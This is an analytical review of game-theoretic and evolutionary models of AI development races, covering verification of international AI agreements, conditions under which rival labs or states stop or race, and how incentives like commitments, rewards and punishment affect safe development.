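### Adding exposure to Gan's model

The simplest way to include this danger is to raise the price of monitoring. If exposure raises the price by a quarter, the window the countries need grows from 6.89 to 8.6 months, and cooperation ends at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If exposure raises the price by more than about three-quarters, the countries cannot cooperate even at the start.

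Coe and Vaynman's argument implies a stricter limit on monitoring, one that more spending cannot raise. Suppose that above 0.05 findings per month, one side would learn enough to prefer attacking. By Gan's formulas, cooperation then ends at around month 16, and halving the price of monitoring does not extend it. Matched safety research still extends it to around month 21, because it makes cheating less tempting. If the limit is below 0.032 findings per month, no agreement can begin.

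Inspections could also leak research. Plan A would make research transparent, which might help the follower learn faster. If leaks doubled the rate of diffusion, the initial catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about eight under the simple formula.

As computing power grows, a secret programme succeeds sooner, so inspections must reveal more for the agreement to work, but the amount each side can safely reveal stays the same. Inspection tools that reveal less for each violation they catch are therefore worth more than cheaper ones.

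### What inspectors could observe

The United States and China have so far agreed to hold talks on AI but not to limit its development. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Trump and Xi have since agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

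Researchers have suggested going much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the two countries that would cap the computing power used in training and enforce the cap by tracking chips and checking their use. Under Plan A, a similar proposal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in data centres that both sides audit.

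Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check such rules, for projects that use thousands of chips for months:

| Method | What it would observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Traces of what each chip has run | Suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Taps on the links between chips | Data passing between them | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
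| Sensors such as power meters | Whether activity matches declared work | Checking may need a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts reveal | Third parties cannot easily check it |

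Methods that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and external devices until engineers make substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes an external method that records the data flowing in and out of a cluster. The record is raw evidence of computing use, so inspectors would still have to work out whether that use broke the rules.

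Several of these tools are meant to ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, as the missile sensor was. In a 2026 report, the American think tank IFP discusses "AI inspectors", trusted AI systems that would examine secret files, report only whether a country had broken the agreement, and then wipe their memory. They resemble the third-party monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggest and have the same weakness, since each country must believe that the other has not tampered with them. IFP considers none of these technologies mature and estimates that barely 50 people work on them worldwide. An agreement made today would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could visit sites now, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

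Undeclared data centres are the hardest to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that satellites can reliably spot sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a government actively hides its sites, outsiders cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 2025 proposal would monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

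*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise finds that monitoring known chips cannot rule out research in small secret data centres. That research could make the problem worse, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Gan holds the cost of monitoring constant throughout the pause. If that cost rises as violations get smaller, cooperation ends sooner.

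New chips are easier to track because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three make the memory they need. If every new chip went to a monitored site, a secret programme would have to rely on chips hidden before the pause. Its computing power would stop growing, and the response window would shrink far more slowly than in Gan's example.

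## Models of stopping when the rival may never stop

In the pause Gan describes, either country can restart development if the other cheats. A company that closes its frontier programme for good can't threaten to restart, because its researchers leave and its investors take their money elsewhere. So it has to judge before closing the programme whether its rival will stop too.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, written two months before their pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop.

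### How far firms go when each can see the other stop

In one model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can end both firms' profits, at a hazard rate that depends on how far the leader has advanced. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

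A firm whose rival has stopped gains from advancing as long as its profits grow at a faster rate than the hazard. In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a market according to how advanced they are. Further progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 because its product improves. If the firms are level, it adds another 0.5 because customers switch from the rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of technology. The formulas then give these stopping points:

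| | Technology level | Hazard rate there | Chance of a disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best for the two firms jointly** | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% |
| **Lower bound in equilibrium** | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% |
| **Upper bound in equilibrium** | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% |

At the upper bound, a firm that sees its rival stop wants to stop too. Each firm therefore knows that the other will stop as soon as it does, and neither gains by going further. Before that point, if one firm stopped, the other would carry on for a while and take the first firm's customers, so stopping early doesn't end the race.

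The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Such a rival has few customers left to lose, so the firm has less reason to continue. The last firm to stop in a real contest has at least as much to gain from continuing, so no equilibrium ends before that point.

The two firms would both be better off stopping at 1.01, because each gains customers only by taking them from the other. But they can't enforce an agreement to stop there. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different times before it. In the equilibrium they calculate for this example, both firms continue to the upper bound. Perfect visibility keeps the race finite, but a disaster has probably happened by the time it ends.

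### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The detection rate, ω, is the chance per unit of time that the news arrives, so the average delay is 1/ω.

*Racing to Ruin* illustrates this with the pacing model's profit rule, with α = 0.5 for the gain from a firm's own progress and β = 0.25 for the harm from its rival's. The discount rate *r* is 0.1 and the hazard rate λ is a constant 1. Because the hazard exceeds α, both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other. The values below are multiples of a firm's current profit:

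- If both have stopped, each firm's profits last forever and are worth 1/*r* = 10.
- If both race forever, each firm's profits are worth 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85 = 1.18.
- If one has stopped and the other never does, the stopped firm's profits are worth 1/(*r* + λ + β) = 1/1.35 = 0.74.

A firm that stops first begins with a prospect worth 0.74, which improves to 10 if its rival hears the news in time and stops too. Allowing for the delay, stopping first is worth

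0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35).

This equals the 1.18 from racing forever when ω is *r*α/(λ − α + β) = 1/15. If detection is slower than that, racing forever is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by stopping alone. Stopping together is also an equilibrium. If detection is faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

At a rate of 1/15, the news takes 15 units of time to arrive on average, while a race in this example lasts an average of one unit before disaster. The firm is willing to stop first even though its rival has only about a 6 per cent chance of hearing the news before a disaster, because safety is worth so much more than racing. A more dangerous technology lowers the threshold further. Delayed news alone therefore does little to deter a firm from stopping here, provided each firm is sure that the other would respond.

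Above the threshold, each firm would still rather stop second, since it keeps advancing until it learns that its rival has stopped. This makes the contest a war of attrition, a model that the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in the 1970s to study fights between animals. Suppose two animals each lose 1 for every day they keep up a contest, and the one that stays longer wins 10. Each is willing to stay another day only if its rival has at least about a 10 per cent chance of giving up that day. If both give up at that rate, the contest lasts five days on average. If the prize is only 1, each gives up at ten times the rate and the contest lasts half a day on average.

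Faster detection reduces what a firm can gain by holding out in the same way. With an average detection delay of 0.1 time units, a firm gets 9.53 if its rival has already stopped and 8.90 if it stops first, so it can gain about 0.63 by holding out. If both hold out for 0.1 time units, each loses about 0.72, so neither has reason to wait long. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once detection is fast enough, the firms overshoot the upper bound by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

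### A rival that may never stop

In the models so far, each firm knows that its rival is rational and shares its view of the danger. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that even a small doubt about a rival's type can matter a lot.

In a simplified version of their argument, a company may be "tough", meaning that it starts a price war against anyone who enters its market. An entrant gains 1 if the company gives way and loses 1 in a price war. If the chance of toughness is 30 per cent, a single entrant expects to gain 0.4, so it enters. But if a second entrant is watching, an ordinary company may fight the first one in order to look tough. If a fight costs it 1 and keeping the second entrant out is worth 3, it fights 43 per cent of the time in equilibrium. The first entrant then faces a 60 per cent chance of a price war, so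 it stays away.

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is either rational or a type that never stops, and only the firm itself knows which. A firm could behave like the second type without being foolish if it estimated the hazard at below 0.5, the rate at which its own progress raises its profits, because it would then keep advancing after its rival stopped. A firm that is unsure of its rival's type may therefore be unsure whether the rival takes the danger seriously.

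A rational firm may keep racing because it fears being the only one to stop, not because it wants to look tough, as a company that starts a price war does. Its rival sees only that it is still racing, and learns nothing about which type of firm it faces if a firm that never stops would behave the same way.

### Three zones of trust

Let *p* be the chance that a rival is rational, which Fudenberg and Koh call trust. They distinguish two ways of stopping. Both firms may stop on an agreed date, without waiting for evidence, or one may stop first and hope that the other follows. With the numbers above and a detection rate of 0.5, a firm faces these payoffs:

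| What a rational rival does | What the firm does | Payoff if the rival is rational | Payoff if the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops now | Stops now | 10 | 0.74 |
| Stops now | Races until it hears | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Races until it hears | Stops now | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Races until it hears | Keeps racing | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Whichever way the firms try to stop, a firm that stops beside a rival that never will loses 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44. On an agreed date, stopping rather than waiting for news gains 10 − 5.45 = 4.55 if the rival is rational. The firm therefore stops if

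4.55*p* ≥ 0.44(1 − *p*).

The odds that the rival is rational, *p*/(1 − *p*), must be at least 0.096, which means a *p* of 8.7 per cent. A firm that stops first gains only 3.24 − 1.18 = 2.07 if the rival is rational, so it needs odds of 0.211, or a *p* of 17.4 per cent. These two cutoffs divide trust into three zones:

- **Below 8.7 per cent**, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and a disaster is certain. At every moment a rational firm does better by racing until it hears that its rival has stopped. Since both wait for news, none ever comes.
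- **Between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent**, rational firms may stop together at once or race forever. Each will stop if it expects the other to, but neither will go first.
- **Above 17.4 per cent**, a firm gains by stopping first if it expects its rival to race until it hears. Two rational firms can't both be certain to race forever, and the chance that they do is at most (0.211/odds)². That limit is 40 per cent when trust is 25 per cent and about 4 per cent when trust is 50 per cent.

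Even in the third zone, if the rival is the type that never stops, disaster follows whatever a rational firm does.

The cutoffs are low because the hazard is so high that racing is almost worthless. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas imply that rational firms race forever in every equilibrium unless trust is above about 38 per cent. Stopping therefore requires more trust when the technology is less dangerous, so labs that see the danger as moderate could find it harder to stop than labs that expect disaster soon.

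### How faster news can prevent a stop

Better monitoring helps a firm that wants to stop first, because its rival learns sooner that it has stopped. It also means that a firm that has agreed to stop on a set date loses less by waiting, since it can keep racing a little longer, check that its rival has stopped, and then follow.

| Detection rate | Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
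|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 0.91 | 1.1 | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

If two firms each face odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, their trust, or the probability of a rational rival, is about 8.3 per cent. At a detection rate of 0.25, they can stop together on a set date. A firm that waited for confirmation would lose 5.88 if its rival is rational and gain 0.44 if its rival never stops. Weighted by probability, the loss is 0.49 and the gain is 0.40, so the firm keeps to the date. At a detection rate of 0.5, the average loss from waiting falls to 0.38 while the average gain stays at 0.40, so each firm prefers to wait and they no longer stop together.

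The change comes at a detection rate of about 0.43. Between there and about 1.79, neither way of stopping works, and both firms race to disaster. Above 1.79, one firm does better by stopping first, but the firms still cannot stop together. A modest improvement in monitoring from just below 0.43 therefore does harm, and a stop becomes possible again only when detection is about four times as fast.

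The recovery is also incomplete. At a detection rate of 2, the worst equilibrium could still have up to a 90 per cent chance that two rational firms both race forever. Even instant news lowers that limit only to 30 per cent. The best outcome requires the firms to agree on which of them stops first, and each would prefer that the other did.

This result concerns news that a firm has stopped, so it differs from the earlier finding that revealing capabilities can make close rivals cut corners. It depends on low trust. If each firm put the chance that its rival is rational at 50 per cent, they could stop together at every detection rate in the table, and the only effect of faster news would be to make stopping first more attractive. Monitoring is most likely to backfire between firms that barely trust each other and rely on a shared date to stop.

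### When the danger outlasts the race

The advantage of stopping comes from the assumption that it ends the danger. That assumption is reasonable for a disaster that occurs while a lab is training or testing a new system, but not for AI systems that stay dangerous for as long as people use them or thieves can steal them.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that remains at its highest level after both firms have stopped. A firm then weighs its gain from advancing against the increase in a danger it already faces, and stops only when the gain has fallen to λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises with technology. If the hazard is constant, λ′ is zero and the danger, however severe, gives the firm no reason to stop.

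In the market example, the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4, so this fraction cannot exceed 0.4. The gain from advancing beside an equally advanced rival is 0.8, so the model's upper bound disappears and the model does not guarantee that the firms will stop. Raising the hazard everywhere by the same amount makes restraint even harder, because firms that expect a disaster anyway have less future profit to protect.

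Even if each firm can immediately see when the other stops, stopping could be harder to coordinate if both firms' systems add to the danger. A firm that stopped would lower the risk for its rival, which might encourage the rival to race for longer. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture this but have not proved it.

### Racing because the rival will deploy anyway

Each side in a war of attrition wants to move second. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead treats AGI deployment as a preemption game, in which each side wants to move first and acts sooner than it would like for fear of coming second.

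Suppose that AGI has a 50 per cent chance of working safely and that each of two states would lose 1,000 in a disaster. The state that deploys AGI loses 5 whether or not it is safe, and gains *V* if it is. The other state gains nothing from a safe AGI. The deploying state therefore expects 0.5*V* − 500 − 5, while the other expects −500 because the disaster would hit it too. Deploying is better than letting the other state deploy whenever *V* is above 10.

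The expected cost of disaster, 500, appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so even if a disaster cost 2,000 instead of 1,000, a state would still rather deploy than follow for any prize above 10. But a state that ignored its rival would deploy only for a prize above 1,010 in the original example, or 2,010 with the larger disaster. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where states race even though they expect to lose by doing so.

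The calculation assumes that the rival will deploy. If *V* is 100, deploying brings −455 and following brings −500, but if neither state ever deploys, each gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too. Tan responds to models in which restraint is possible by saying that his model begins with the race already under way and the rival accelerating by default. That may describe some moments in a race, but it assumes an answer to whether rivals can stop.

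If the state is slightly unsure whether the rival will deploy, the size of the disaster again affects its decision. Suppose the rival deploys with probability *q* if the state waits. Waiting is then worth −500*q*, so with a prize of 100 the state deploys only if *q* is above 91 per cent. If the disaster costs 2,000, the threshold rises to 95.5 per cent, so a larger disaster now favours restraint.

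Tan assumes that safety improves with research, but compares leading and following at the same level of safety, so the comparison omits any improvement made before the rival deploys. If the rival needed another year and the chance of a safe AGI rose from 50 to 60 per cent in that time, following would be worth −400, which is better than deploying now.

By contrast, confidence in its own safety work gives a state more reason to deploy. If a state believes its AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, following is worth −600, so the state would rather deploy, at −505, even if the prize were worthless. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the larger this "saviour premium" becomes. Two states can each believe that they are the safer one, in which case each has more reason to race the more it fears a disaster.

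### Changing the prize or the penalty

Because the shared disaster cancels out in his model, Tan looks for payments that only one side would have to make. If the winner had to give a quarter of the prize to the loser, the prize needed to set off a race would rise from 10 to 20. At a 45 per cent share it would be 100, and with an equal split neither state would gain by deploying first. But the winner might refuse to pay, since a state with a monopoly on AGI would have little to fear from breaking its promise, as in Patell and Guest's power shift problem.

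The alternative is a penalty for unsafe deployment. Because nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe, Tan suggests that developers put up the money in advance and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate. To make a state as careful as a planner who counted both sides' losses, the penalty would have to be twice each side's loss from the disaster, or 2,000 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much, but a penalty of 100 for a failed AGI would still raise the prize needed from 10 to 110.

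Tan also expects monitoring to have different effects at different stages. Early on, a leader that can see its rival is years away can take its time. Near the end, a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. He argues this in words rather than equations, and the second effect is possible only if the laggard has a system it can deploy.

### A laggard that gambles

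Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, look more closely at that laggard. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or try to use the technology to win a decisive advantage. A more powerful version is more likely to win but more dangerous, and a state that knows more can use the same version more safely. In the main model, a state that reaches the top level of knowledge can win without risk.

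Each state's utility is −1 in a disaster, 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is the enmity between the states. Enmity is below 1, so losing is always better than a disaster.

The paper's illustration does not specify how well the basic version of the technology works. If each attempt with it ends the race 14 per cent of the time, a leader has a 13 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of disaster on each attempt. A less knowledgeable laggard has a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of disaster.

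The laggard accepts these terrible odds if enmity is 0.9. The leader will probably win if the laggard waits, so waiting is worth about −0.91, compared with about −0.85 for trying. At an enmity of 0.6, losing is bearable, so the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, it can use the basic version as safely as its rival.

| Enmity | Overall risk with one state behind | Overall risk once they are level |
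|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 7% |

A close race is therefore much safer than an uneven one when enmity is high and the laggard has a risk worth taking. In the one-shot models, close rivals usually took the greatest risks. Here, level rivals can wait, because each may win later with a safer version. A laggard too far behind to win stops taking risks, so the danger is greatest when the laggard is behind but still able to win. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is close enough to win only by cutting a corner.

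Making the technology safer can also make disaster more likely. In another of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and states are cautious about using the most powerful version available to them while it carries a high risk of disaster. If safety research cuts that risk from 22 to 16 per cent, both states start using it, and the model's overall risk of disaster rises from about 4 to 17 per cent. Economists call this risk compensation. At high enmity, states use the dangerous version anyway, so the same research is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues find largely similar results when the most powerful version stays dangerous even at the top level of knowledge.

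### Why the models disagree

The two models differ mainly in what a rival does when its opponent holds back. In Tan's model the rival deploys anyway, which makes it the same as the type that never stops in *Racing to Ruin*. Against that type, the two models give the same result. A firm gets 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) from racing and 1/(*r* + λ + β) from stopping, so racing is better however large the hazard λ is. The danger can deter a firm only if its rival might respond.

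The models also differ in why a player would wait. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping protects the firms only if both stop, and neither learns anything about safety in the meantime. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state waits in order to learn, so it may hold back even if it doesn't expect its rival to do the same. Their model is the better guide if safety research progresses quickly during a delay, but trust in the rival matters more if the only benefit of a delay is to avoid building something dangerous.

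Finally, the models differ in the payoff for coming second. In Tan's model the loser gets nothing, while in *Racing to Ruin* a firm that stops still earns profits, which shrink only while its rival keeps advancing. The second assumption is more plausible for companies selling similar products than for states that fear conquest. If a brief lead let one side dominate the other permanently, a firm could not safely stop and wait for the news.

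Trust is also harder to establish with more than two firms. If a firm has four rivals and thinks each is 80 per cent likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is 41 per cent, assuming their attitudes are independent. Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound extends to any number of firms that can see each other stop, but their zones of trust cover only two firms.

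## Simulations of developers who copy what succeeds

The players in the models so far choose their actions based on the payoffs and what they expect a rival to do. Developers may instead copy whoever is doing well. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain animal behaviour, studies a population whose members each follow a fixed rule. Rules that earn higher payoffs become more common, although nobody calculates an equilibrium.

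Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built an evolutionary model of an AI race in *To regulate or not* to study when regulation would help, since there is little data on such races. They and others have since extended the model.

### How a rule spreads

The model has a population of 100 developers, who race each other in pairs. From time to time one developer compares its average payoff with that of another, picked at random. It copies the other's rule with probability

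1/[1 + exp(−β*d*)],

where *d* is how much more the other earns and β is now the selection strength. If the other earns 10 more, the chance of copying is 50 per cent at a β of 0, 52 per cent at 0.01, 73 per cent at 0.1 and almost 100 per cent at 1. A low β represents developers who cannot easily tell what works, or who make mistakes when they copy.

Imitation alone cannot bring back a rule that has died out, so the model adds mutation, in which a developer occasionally tries a rule at random. Han and colleagues assume that mutation is so rare that each new rule either takes over the whole population or disappears before the next one arrives. If payoffs made no difference, a new rule used by a single developer in a population of 100 would take over 1 per cent of the time. The model predicts the share of time that the population spends under each rule in the very long run.

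### Three levels of risk

A race lasts until one developer completes a set number of development steps and wins a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster. A developer that always skips them faces a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its own gains, and one that skips them half the time faces half that risk. Each developer follows one of three rules: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, or Conditionally Safe, which starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move.

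In the main example the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 safe steps, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. Payoffs are averages per round. Two safe developers share the prize after 100 rounds, so each gets 50 per round. An unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds, so it gets 150 per round if it wins the whole prize and 75 if it wins half. We can leave out sales along the way for now, since they add only a few units per round.

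| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 150(1 − *p*) | 75(1 − *p*) |

Developers earn more if all of them are safe than if none is when 50 exceeds 75(1 − *p*), which requires the risk *p* to be above 33 per cent. In a large population, however, imitation spreads whichever rule earns more when half the developers follow each one. Safe developers then average 25 and unsafe ones 112.5(1 − *p*), so safety spreads only if the risk is above 78 per cent. If unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

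| Chance of disaster | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff if all are safe** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Payoff if all are unsafe** | 67.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| **Rule that imitation favours** | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| **Han and colleagues' name for the region** | Innovation zone | Dilemma zone | Compliance zone |

When the risk is 60 per cent, forcing all developers to be safe raises payoffs by two-thirds, because imitation would otherwise lead most of them to be reckless. At 10 per cent, the same rule cuts payoffs by about a quarter. At 90 per cent, developers end up safe without it. Han and colleagues therefore warn against regulating an AI race before knowing which of these cases applies.

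These regions correspond to different games: deadlock below a risk of 33 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma between 33 and 67 per cent, and a stag hunt above 67 per cent. Adding imitation makes it possible to predict which of the stag hunt's two equilibria a population will reach. When the risk is between 67 and 78 per cent, the population reaches the worse one.

Reaching the better outcome can also take a very long time. At a risk of 90 per cent, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one only once about 19 of the 100 developers are safe. With a β of 0.1, the formulas imply that safe behaviour spreads from a single developer to an otherwise unsafe population about once in 14,000 attempts. Safety still wins in the long run because a change from a safe population to an unsafe one is even rarer.

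### Why copying a rival's last move doesn't help

The Conditionally Safe strategy resembles tit-for-tat, which can sustain restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in this race it moves neither boundary. A developer using it takes precautions in the first round and falls half a step behind an unsafe rival. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival wins the prize. The cheater in Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden progress keeps its lead for the same reason.

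Exposing unsafe developers also does little if they lose only their sales. Two unsafe developers each earn about 2 per round from sales, compared with 75 from the prize. Even a longer loss of sales doesn't change the result, so a regulator would have to affect a developer's speed or its claim to the prize.

Sales matter much more when the prize is a million rounds away. Two safe developers then earn about 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each before accounting for the risk of disaster. Both do better by skipping precautions as long as that risk is below 50 per cent, but Conditionally Safe developers displace unsafe ones once it reaches 25 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that in a long race, policy may need to encourage risk-taking.

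Without monitoring, that conclusion depends on an odd feature of the payoff formula, which assigns no risk of disaster to a Conditionally Safe developer facing an unsafe rival, even though that developer skips precautions in almost every round. If it bore the same risk as its rival, the Conditionally Safe strategy would start to spread at a risk of 50 per cent instead of 25, and the gap would close. Monitoring can still produce too much caution. If outsiders expose unsafe work in half of all rounds, Always Safe spreads at any level of risk, even below 33 per cent, where developers would earn more if they all skipped precautions.

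### Whose welfare the model counts

The innovation zone is where the model's advice against regulation is strongest, and two assumptions make it larger.

The model assumes that a disaster does no harm to the public. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster destroys the rival's gains too, but it still left out harm to people outside the race. The boundaries for a short race did not move, because a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one has little left to lose. If a disaster harmed the public ten times as much as it harmed the developer, the risk at which universal safety becomes better for everyone would fall from 33 to 3 per cent. Imitation would still favour unsafe development up to a risk of 78 per cent, because developers would not bear the extra harm.

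Using payoffs per round also assumes that winning sooner is worth proportionally more, as it would be if developers went straight on to another similar race. If the race happens once and only the total prize matters, two unsafe developers share the same 10,000 as two safe ones. If we ignore sales and the cost of precautions, universal safety is then better at any risk above zero, and the innovation zone disappears. Imitation favours safety when the risk is above 67 per cent. A single race to AGI probably falls between these two cases, because getting the benefits earlier is worth something.

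### Punishing the reckless or rewarding the careful

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model safe developers who can give up some of their own speed to change a rival's. A safe developer might slow an unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge and staff.

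Punishment works best when it slows the target much more than the punisher. If punishing lowers the safe developer's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the unsafe one's from 1.5 to 0.5, the safe developer wins the race. Even a developer that gives up all its own progress to stop its rival completely can make safety spread throughout the dilemma zone, because neither side then reaches the prize. But effective punishment also suppresses unsafe development in the innovation zone, where all the developers would earn more by developing unsafely.

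Rewards avoid this problem. A reward has to speed up the recipient by more than it slows the giver, and developers who give rewards do badly because other safe developers accept the help without returning it. Rewarders are therefore always rare, but they can displace unsafe developers before ordinary safe developers displace them. If a reward adds 3 to a safe partner's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, rewarders have the advantage over unsafe developers once the risk reaches 44 per cent, while ordinary safe developers have it only once the risk reaches 78 per cent. Unsafe developers can then invade the ordinary safe ones again, so the population cycles.

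Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and punishment when regulators know early on that the risk is high. That advice depends on the assumption that wrongly slowing a safe technology does about as much harm as wrongly speeding up a dangerous one. The assumption is reasonable for many products but poor for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe.

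### Promises made before the race

Voluntary commitments come closer to solving the dilemma. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can agree to be safe before they race. Either may refuse, and sanctions apply only to a developer that makes the promise and breaks it.

If its rival refuses to commit, a committed developer skips precautions too, so the refuser gets no head start. Each then earns 75(1 − *p*), while two committed developers earn 50 each. Leaving aside cheats and any cost of committing, a developer that offers to commit, even the first to do so, never earns less than a refuser once the risk passes 33 per cent, the same point at which safety becomes better for the developers as a group. A Conditionally Safe developer, by contrast, learns that its rival is unsafe only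 after falling behind.

In the simulations, developers who refuse to commit to safety dominate at low risk, and those who commit and punish cheats take over at intermediate risk. At high risk, most developers act safely without an agreement. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the target, some developers survive by promising safety and then cheating.

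Han and colleagues assume that each developer sees after every round whether its partner kept the promise. A company could hide an unsafe training run for much longer than one round. The result also depends on committed developers being willing to race recklessly against anyone who refuses to commit. This protects them from exploitation but makes the race more dangerous if even one rival refuses.

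### Developers with unequal influence

In the basic model every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, place up to 1,024 developers on networks where each races against and copies only its neighbours. A grid, where every developer has four neighbours, gives almost the same results as the basic model. Scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many connections and most developers have few, reduce unsafe development across much of the dilemma zone.

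Hubs matter because a developer's score is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. A successful hub has a very high score, so its many neighbours copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each score by the number of neighbours, the benefit nearly disappears. The result therefore requires developers to copy rivals that compete in many races, even if those rivals do no better in each race.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race, converting these hubs greatly reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone and does less to slow progress where the risk is low. In a long race, converting the single largest hub out of 1,000 developers usually makes the whole population safe, even when developers would earn more by taking risks. They suggest that regulators could focus on a few influential developers. The developers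 in this model differ only in their connections, so it doesn't show what happens when one has more computing power or better researchers, as in the models of leaders and laggards.

### Customers, regulators and the press

More recent models add people who react to what developers do. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) has separate populations of users, developers and regulators, all of whom adapt. In the model, regulators need their own incentive to regulate well, which users can supply by trusting AI only when regulation is effective, provided enforcement isn't too expensive.

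The press may also help make AI development safer. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), coverage of misconduct damages a developer's reputation and can make safe products spread. Coverage doesn't have this effect if it is unreliable, or if following the news or making a product safe costs too much.

In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users and developers interact repeatedly, and trust is a habit of checking less often. The population ends up in one of three states: users avoid unsafe AI, widely adopt unsafe AI, or widely adopt safe AI. The third is more likely when monitoring takes few resources and sanctions are meaningful. Neither regulation alone nor blind trust is enough to produce it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* fits a four-strategy evolutionary model to choices made in an experiment.

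These simulations suit products that people can stop buying. Users have much less influence over an AI model that a company keeps for its own research, or over a secret government project.

### Can a few companies or two states evolve?

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, accept that a race may end with only a few teams, or even two. Adding more teams to each race makes the dilemma worse. With five teams in every race, safe behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 94 per cent, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones.

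The size of the population matters too, even if developers still race in pairs. With the same payoffs, the imitation formula gives these thresholds:

| Developers in the population | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk above which imitation favours safety** | None | 90% | 85% | 81% | 78% |

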